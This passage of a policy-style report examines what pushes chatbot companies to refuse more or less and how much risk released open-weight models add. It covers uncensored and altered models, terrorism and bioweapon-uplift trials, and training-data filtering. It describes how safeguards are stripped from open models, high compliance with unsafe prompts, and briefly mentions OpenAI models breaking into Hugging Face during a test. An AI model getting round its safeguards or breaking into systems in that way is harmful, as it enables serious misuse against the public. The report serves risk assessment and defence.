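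OpenAI also had other reasons to drop its plan for an erotic chatbot. Its developers had trouble getting models to write explicit text after years of training them to avoid it, and they had to keep illegal material out of the training data. The company was also cutting side projects, and it closed its video app, Sora, the same week. Ta Nea's *Η OpenAI παγώνει το σχέδιο για ερωτικό chatbot* (2026) adds that OpenAI was preparing to go public, possibly later that year. Executives might have dropped the plan to reassure future shareholders, even if no current shareholder had objected.

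As of 6 September 2026, the plan still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT's limits on erotica remained. Altman had pressed for fewer restrictions, while the advisers, some staff and reportedly some investors had opposed this. Even if the investors' opposition was decisive, it helped keep an existing restriction rather than create a new one.

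### Payment firms and app stores

Payment firms can put more direct pressure on a company than most investors can, because a website that can't accept cards can lose much of its income almost at once. In April 2025 Civitai, a site where people share open-weight image models and the pictures made with them, tightened its rules on sexual content under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor dropped it anyway in May. Civitai, which also faced new laws on fake intimate images, then banned material that imitates real people. Civitai blamed the payment companies for the loss of card payments, so the cause is much clearer here than in OpenAI's case.

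Something similar happened at the games shop Steam in July 2025, when its owner, Valve, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many sexual games. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had been urging payment firms to act. Mastercard denied that it had assessed any game or required any restriction. Valve replied that Mastercard had communicated with the processors and banks, which then cited a Mastercard rule about transactions that could damage its brand. When a demand passes through several companies, each can plausibly deny responsibility for it.

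No major chatbot company has publicly blamed a payment firm for a chatbot's refusal. Card networks' rules would give OpenAI a reason to be careful with erotica, but the reports on its adult mode don't mention those rules.

App stores can remove an app, and Apple's rules forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material". American lawmakers asked Apple and Google in January 2026 to remove Grok and X. Yet Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, covers a report that explicit uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, so the stores' rules have not kept sexual content from becoming Grok's main use.

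### Lawsuits over suicides, minors and sexual images

Lawsuits push chatbot companies almost entirely towards more caution, because a family can seek damages for a conversation that contributed to a death, while someone who didn't get a useful answer has little to sue over.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. The company mentioned press reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban, so the lawsuit was probably one of several causes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

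Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. In September OpenAI announced that it would limit ChatGPT's answers to users it judged to be minors, a decision Babel attributes to the lawsuit. OpenAI said it would treat people as under 18 when it was unsure of their age, so some adults now get a teenager's restrictions until they prove they are older.

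The Raines later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules by replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep talking. OpenAI denies responsibility for their son's death. If a court accepted the Raines' argument, developers would have a reason to go back to refusing outright on this subject, even though users tend to prefer partial help to a refusal.

Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX's AI companies over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made of children and of adults who had not consented. Oregon is suing under its consumer protection law and accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s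 SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The companies blame users who broke their rules and worked around the safeguards, and say they tightened the protections promptly.

Legal pressure can lead to restrictions that don't work very well, as happened with Grok. xAI limited sexualised images of real people in January 2026, but Reuters found in February that Grok still made them, even when told that the subjects had not consented. On 26 March an Amsterdam court ordered xAI and X to stop making and spreading such images in the Netherlands or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* reports the ruling and a small test in which Wired submitted two prompts taken from Grok to other services. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude rejected both, and Gemini accepted one. These companies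 face many of the same laws as xAI, so the law alone can't explain the differences in what they refuse.

### Government orders and content rules

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 is the clearest case of outside pressure on a chatbot, because its effect was immediate. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one named company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable. Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company switched both models off for everyone in response.

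Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department first allowed access for selected trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that it did so after Anthropic added more safeguards. The order limited who could use the models, but Anthropic apparently had to restrict the models themselves further before the controls were lifted. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, DW reports, but issued no comparable public order.

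China directly regulates the content of chatbots' answers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including Alibaba and Moonshot AI by asking them large numbers of questions.

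A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires providers to keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Some of the questions it should answer concern China's political system, history and culture, so a model that refused everything sensitive would fail. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models sometimes give false or evasive answers on these subjects instead of refusing, and the standard may be part of the reason. The published rules are strong evidence of pressure on Chinese services, but they don't show how any one company trained its model.

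### Pressure to refuse less

In July 2026 the technology site Gizmodo published complaints about Grok that it had obtained from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. The article's title, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026), comes from one of them. The complaints show that some customers want fewer limits even on a comparatively permissive chatbot, but a handful of angry users is too few to show how widespread that demand is.

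Competition lets customers act on that demand. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety rules of April 2025, allowed the company to loosen its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The conditions included publicly acknowledging the change and checking that it would not greatly increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is OpenAI's own statement that a rival's choices could affect its restrictions, and it is better evidence of rivals' influence than any filing offers of investors' influence. It doesn't show that OpenAI ever used the exception.

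Cheap open models add to this pressure because a customer can switch to one without permission. Hugging Face switched to one during its break-in. But no closed developer has said it relaxed a refusal because of open models.

Business customers have won a documented change to monitoring, but not to refusals. Anthropic had required companies using its strongest models to let it retain their data so that it could look for misuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to objections from large customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement, designed with more than 100 customers, that stores the data on cloud systems the customers control but still lets Anthropic's systems check it for misuse. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's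 *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, so competition may also have influenced the decision.

Politicians have also complained about refusals and bias. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to embrace "intellectual freedom". It wrote that people should be able to explore controversial subjects "without arbitrary restrictions", though instructions for building a bomb would stay off limits. Donald Trump had returned to office a few weeks before, and allies such as David Sacks had accused ChatGPT of left-wing bias. Only the timing suggests a political motive, and OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the administration, saying it had long believed in giving users more control.

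In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order gives developers a financial reason to avoid answers that look partisan, which could mean fewer refusals on political topics or different answers.

The US military has pressed harder for looser restrictions. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Nolan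 (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic, which had still not accepted the Pentagon's terms, has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and warns investors that it could lose customers because of the dispute.

The government punished Anthropic in February for restricting its models too much, then suspended two of them in June, partly because their restrictions were weak. The actions concerned different uses, but they make it hard to describe the government as simply for or against restrictions.

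### How the pressures compare

The last column of the table rates how strong the evidence is that each pressure changed what a company's models will do or who can use them.

| Pressure | Pushes towards | Mechanism | Dated case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | More refusals | Withholding money or objecting in private | OpenAI shelves adult mode, March 2026 | Weak: unnamed sources, no written request, other likely causes |
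| Payment firms | More refusals | Cutting off card payments | Civitai, April–May 2025; Steam, July 2025 | Strong for image and game sites; none for a major chatbot |
| App stores | More refusals | Removing the app | Lawmakers' request about Grok, January 2026 | Weak: explicit use stayed dominant |
| Lawsuits | More refusals | Damages, penalties and court orders | ChatGPT's limits for minors, September 2025 | Fairly strong for minors; weak for adults |
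| US export controls | Less access, more safeguards | Requiring a licence for foreign users | Claude Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Very strong on access; moderate on refusals |
| China's content rules | More political refusals and approved answers | Assessment before public launch | Rules from August 2023; model reviews in 2024 | Strong, though not for any one model's training |
| Users and rival companies | Fewer refusals | Customers leaving for a less restricted service | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Moderate: OpenAI allowed for it, with no known use |
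| Cheap open models | Fewer refusals | Customers running a model themselves | Hugging Face switches to GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Strong that customers switch; weak that closed models change |
| Business customers | Looser monitoring | Refusing to buy | Anthropic's data-retention change, 2026 | Strong, but not about refusals |
| Political complaints | Fewer refusals on politics | Public criticism and rules for government purchases | OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | Moderate: the policy changed, but the motive is uncertain |
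| Military buyers | Fewer limits on use | Cancelling contracts and blacklisting | Pentagon dispute, from February 2026 | Strong that the pressure exists; Anthropic did not yield |

### Whether open-weight developers escape

Few of these pressures affect a person who already has a model's weights and runs it on a private computer, because no payment firm, app store or regulator has to approve the questions they ask it. Developers who publish weights are less free, because most of them are companies that have offices and customers and must obey governments.

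Chinese developers meet their government's rules before they publish anything. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that are not offered to the public there. A company could therefore train one model for its Chinese app and publish a less restricted one for everybody else, but training two large models costs more than training one. DeepSeek does not seem to have published a less restricted version of R1, since outsiders had to retrain the published weights before the model would answer questions on suppressed topics.

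American companies are also as cautious with their open models as they are with their commercial chatbots. OpenAI faces pressure from lawsuits and potential shareholders whatever it releases, and gpt-oss refused more of the hard health prompts than GPT-5 did. Smaller developers that don't run a public chatbot probably face much less of this pressure.

Hosts are easier to pressure than the people who upload models to them. Civitai's payment companies influenced which models it could offer, even though Civitai had not made most of them. The same could happen to companies that rent out language models, since they also take card payments and are subject to the law. Copies of a banned model often survive elsewhere, but finding and running one takes more skill than using a website.

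To achieve the June order's effect with an open-weight model, a government would have to act before the release or take action against the hosts. People who alter models anonymously and give them away are the hardest to reach. They have no investors or card payments to lose, and mainly need a website that will store the files.

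## How much harm released weights add

The harm a released or altered model adds depends on what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost none, because YouTube already has plenty of videos on the subject. A model adds a lot if it lets people do something harmful that used to take years of training.

### Measuring marginal risk

The harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

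1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

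The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list of steps, and six were incomplete. Several of these researchers worked at organisations that favour open models, including Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, but the steps don't favour either side.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two threats and found that open models added considerable risk of the first, fake intimate images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let a non-expert make them of a particular person on a laptop, and real people had already suffered as a result. The researchers thought that open models added little risk of the second, attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model.

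The second answer relied on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. That assumption had weakened by July 2026, when providers' filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

The estimate of added harm also depends on whether an assessor compares an open model with a search engine, a closed model whose safeguards are on, or open models that are already public. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses already public open models as its comparison for biological risk. In a small planning trial, Beam, the company's first open-weight model, gave less assistance than Kimi K3. This is a reasonable defence of a single release, because people could still use Kimi K3 if Beam were withheld. But if every developer argues this way, the total added risk can grow large without any one release looking dangerous. For example, if each of ten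 releases made an attack 10% more likely than before, the attack would end up about 2.6 times as likely.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. A low marginal risk therefore counts in favour of publishing a model, but isn't enough to decide whether to publish it.

### The supply of uncensored models

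Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories (online folders, most of which hold one model), with 43.1 million recorded downloads. They are a small share of the site's more than two million models. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads alone.

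The count is rough. The search terms included "roleplay", so it probably includes some models that still refuse many requests. The same person may also download a model many times.

Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unmodified ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Larger altered models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

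A reply counted as compliant if it gave at least part of what the prompt asked for. The test didn't measure whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone commit a crime. Some prompts were unsafe only by a particular country's standards, such as China's rules on social stability. Sokhansanj concludes that altering a model reduces its ability only slightly, because the altered models seldom returned nonsense. But avoiding nonsense is a weak test of ability, and altered models did lose ability in the reasoning tests described earlier.

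Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models on the same site. Their total is probably higher than counts based on labels because they traced how models descend from one another and included models that never had refusal training. One of these, Mistral-7B, a widely used starting point for other models, had 19 million downloads.

Both counts are more than a year old and cover only Hugging Face. The total is presumably higher now, since people were still publishing altered models every month in 2025, though growth had slowed.

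Altered models have also become larger. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion weights, small enough to fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card. By July 2026 researchers had removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, according to Adam Hadley's 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

Few people can run a model that large, and companies that rent out models seldom offer uncensored ones. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Most people who want an uncensored model therefore have to run a fairly small one themselves. Hadley warns that a host in a permissive country could change this by renting out a large altered model to anyone with an account.

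### What models agree to do

Hadley's article, published by West Point, describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation he founded and directs. The test covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Nearly a third of the roughly 2,500 replies gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. The models refused 57% of requests outright and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous.

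Models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted a harmful aim and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The test found no consistent difference in safety between open and closed models. Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax's model from China close behind. The test included only four closed models, too few for a firm comparison.

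Tech Against Terrorism came closer to measuring marginal risk than most testers, because it compared the models' answers with equivalent web searches and graded the difference. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. These results show what the models can produce, but not how often they produce it or whether a reader could carry out the instructions.

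Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much. They argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, and that AI mainly helps them do familiar things faster. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this reasoning but thinks it makes altered open models more worrying, since they are cheap and easy to use, and no provider can see how they are used. This is convincing for small models, but the largest ones need dozens of specialised chips, so they are not yet cheap or simple for a small group to run.

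*The Safety Divide* reports a smaller test by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Its researchers put ten prompts to 17 open models, ten times each, and scored each model's safeguards out of 100. They judged 14% of replies harmful when the prompt requested Holocaust-denial material, and 44% when it asked for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops.

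Complying with the second request added little risk, because anyone can find a synagogue on an online map and nearly all the addresses that Google's Gemma-3 gave were wrong.

The ADL concludes that open models have weaker safeguards than closed ones, but its own scores are mixed:

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 99 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 94 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Open | 84 |
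| GPT-5 | Closed | 75 |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | Open | 57 |

The ADL left gpt-oss-20b out of most of its results because the model refused nearly everything. GPT-5 may have scored below GPT-4o because of its safe-completion training. The researchers identified harmful replies partly by searching for keywords, and they describe the study as exploratory.

### Criminal use of uncensored models

Lin and colleagues also looked for services that run on uncensored models. They found 52 web applications, 229 open-source programs on GitHub, and 32 listings on three underground forums. Most of the open-source programs offered uncensored chat. The forum listings mainly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced forum members taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to the chatbots that criminals sell.

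This is good evidence that criminals want uncensored models and know where to get them, but much weaker evidence of harm. Lin and colleagues did not trace any victims, and their totals combine criminal tools with adult chat services that may be legal. Some of the erotic content, however, involved children, and that content is harmful in itself, whether or not the user does anything else.

Altered models may also encourage people who are planning violence. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quotes Hunter, a scientist at the American counterterrorism research centre NCITE, who has seen altered models respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb. Hunter worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. Hadley similarly says that small nudges add up over a long conversation. Tech Against Terrorism asked each question only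 once, so its test could not detect this cumulative effect.

The developer of a tool that makes uncensored models told Michigan Public that AI is just a way to process and retrieve information, like a search engine. The comparison works for a single factual question, but unlike a search engine, a model can praise a user's plans for months. Hunter accepts that uncensored models also have legitimate uses, such as helping police simulate possible attacks.

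### A full example: a novice trying to make a virus

Biology has the best evidence on what AI adds, so it is a good subject for all six steps.

The threat is a person with no laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous virus and gets help from an open-weight model on a computer nobody monitors. A trained scientist would be a separate threat because they would use the model differently.

The existing risk comes from people who rely on books, papers and the internet. Bioterrorism has been very rare, although much of the relevant science is public. Early language models didn't seem to change this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which the research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack. Teams with a language model from summer 2023 did not produce significantly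 more workable plans than teams with only the internet.

Existing defences include checks on orders for synthetic DNA, closed models' filters and the difficulty of laboratory work. The United States recently tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Many people take comfort in the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn by doing experiments. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a research group that studies biological threats, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

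For the fourth step, evidence of added risk, the best sources are trials that compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet. Three of them show how much the setting matters:

| Trial | What the novices did | Models | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, summer 2025 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | The newest closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI |
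| Scale AI and SecureBio, published February 2026 | Hard biology problems on a computer | A range of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Answers were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Amazon, published July 2026 | Planned attacks with four kinds of weapon | Models that Amazon was testing before release | Confirmed improvement for radiological weapons only |

In the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

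So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it, but that difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

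In the computer-based trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%, so they were still wrong most of the time. The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that many participants didn't know how to use them effectively.

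Britain's AISI found an effect of similar size in work for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI and Active Site both have results from a laboratory. AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

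In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues had the plans graded by experts who did not know which participants had used AI. The models sometimes gave instruction as good as an expert's, but this did not lead to a confirmed improvement in the plans for biological weapons. Amazon had an interest in that result because it was deciding whether to release its own model, though it also reported the unwelcome finding on radiological weapons.

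*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, and explains part of the gap between laboratory and computer results. One stage required participants to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original study counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this stage as having asked for the right materials, but many had also asked for wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

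Both bad advice from the models and a lack of practical skill therefore seem to have held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

The fifth step is to judge how easily society can defend itself. Biological attacks look harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because vaccines take much longer than software fixes. Society can still make attacks harder by screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND's researchers stress that no single safeguard is enough.

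The sixth and most uncertain step is whether any of these results apply to the open-weight models of late 2026. Active Site used only closed models from 2025. The trials also do not cover experienced scientists, who may gain more than novices because they can spot a wrong answer. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect, and recommends running them about every six months.

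Trial results are also hard to convert into a risk to the public. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than novices' success, since novices account for only part of the danger and success in a trial is only one step towards an attack.

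The evidence suggests that a mid-2025 model would have given a novice little help with laboratory work and rather more with planning on paper. The best open models of December 2026 probably add more risk, but the laboratory evidence is too old to show how much more.

### Documented misuse of closed models

Most well-documented cases of serious misuse involve closed models. Anthropic found people using Claude for suspect biological research and to deceive dating app customers. Grok made sexual images of real people without their consent, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

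These cases show that closed models can do serious harm, but they are weak evidence about whether people misuse open or closed models more. Anthropic could see its own traffic, but similar questions to an open model might leave no record. Closed models also have many more users through popular apps, so more of their misuse would be discovered even if users of both kinds of model were equally likely to cause harm.

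Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker avoids part of this problem because it starts from real plots and attacks. Hadley reports that it contains more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. He does not say how many of the tools were open-weight, or how many of the deaths would have happened without AI. Splitting the cases by type of model would be an easy improvement. The record is also incomplete because it depends on investigators finding out which tools a suspect used, and Hadley notes that court cases reflect conduct from months or years earlier.

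The harm that released weights add also depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. An open model without safeguards would have added little for them. Anthropic has since put much stricter biology filters on its strongest models. The better such filters work, the more risk an equally capable model without them adds.

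### How the answer changes as open models improve

Releasing better open models adds little to some harms because existing ones are already good enough to cause them. Anyone can download a small altered model that writes hateful propaganda or sexual role-play, so withholding the next model would not stop people from producing either.

Estimates of the harm that released weights add go out of date faster for hacking. Hadley reports that in July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.3, released a month later, was much better at writing exploits. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that open models add little risk in finding software flaws is therefore out of date as a description of what the models can do. Whether the overall risk has risen depends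 on how quickly defenders use the same models.

For biology, the delay between closed and open models matters most. In SaferAI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 was only months behind the closed models of 2026, so Active Site's reassuring result applies to models weaker than those anyone can now download. Only organisations with a lot of computing power can run the largest of these, however.

Risk can also grow after a release, even if the weights don't change, as people learn to use models better and developers connect them to search engines and laboratory software. The novices in the computer-based trial often did worse than the AI alone, so they had room to improve with the same models. A test on release day will therefore tend to understate what people can eventually do with a model. Defences can improve over the same period if governments and companies pay for them.

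## Limiting harm when released weights cannot be recalled

A developer can delete its own files of a model it has released, but everyone who downloaded them still has a copy and can share an altered one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces how those copies spread.

The researchers found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. Other people had repackaged these as 8,164 compressed versions, about 2.4 for each original. Compression shrinks a model's files so that it can run on an ordinary computer. The earlier counts of about 8,600 and 11,600 uncensored models therefore probably include many copies of the same models.

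Only 24% of the people who alter models also repackage them, so closing a maker's account leaves the copies in other people's accounts. One maker's 192 models had about 1,800 such copies. A large repackager has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says that this account's 936 compressed versions survive as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many copies it found.

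The supply is also growing faster. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when altering a model became much easier, and about 338 a month after that. The researchers also found 1,643 public applications that used uncensored models, a quarter of which GPT-5 classified as explicitly malicious. Nobody checked the classifications by hand, so the figures are approximate.

Built-in refusals offer little protection, because researchers undid the safeguards in all 21 open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Measures that a developer takes before publishing the weights are the most likely to last.

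### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, but a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, varying mainly what they removed from that text.

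The researchers built the filter from a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on risky biological subjects. The strict version dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training text. A looser version used a small second model to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

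O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the models could not compare the options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall.

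The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text also eroded those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters to companies that want to customise a model without making it less safe.

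There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- The attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined group could afford much more. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material would be the harder thing to get, since the benchmark they used and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to make.
- The models were weak. The unfiltered one answered only about half of the original biology questions correctly. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology.
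- Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. Given a passage that contained the answer, filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones. The researchers point out that someone who can find such a passage could also read it without the model.
- Filtering removes knowledge rather than behaviour. In other studies, models whose developers had filtered out toxic text could still produce it.

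This protection also leaves legitimate virologists with a model that knows less about virology, and the developer cannot restore that knowledge for one trusted user. Virologists can partly make up for this by giving the model the relevant papers.

Lightly filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that cut (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

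### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, which includes much of the knowledge behind dangerous biology. Hacking relies far more on ordinary programming and the ability to carry out long tasks, and developers want their models to have both.

In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave the model extra training on hacking exercises, and it barely improved. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Developers work on these weaknesses with each new model, so filtering security papers out of the training data would not stop a model from getting better at hacking.

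Moonshot's experience supports this, since its filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro lost less than 10 percentage points on the company's own test of hacking skill. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that recent Chinese models have become better at defence. Defenders lose little if a developer can reduce offensive abilities without weakening defensive ones, but the Hugging Face investigation showed that the two are hard to separate.

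### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wanted a full version for vetted laboratories and a filtered one for the public would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from a single training run. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, which did the research with Anthropic.

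One method adds a small block of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. General text trains the shared part of the model as usual. Text about virology always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared part. In the main experiment, about half of the virology batches trained the shared part, because excluding it completely makes the model worse at virology even with the module attached. After training, the developer can delete the module, which removes most of the model's virology ability. With four modules, each either kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 possible models.

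Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio, calculated separately for each subject:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match the modular model ÷ training the ordinary model had in full

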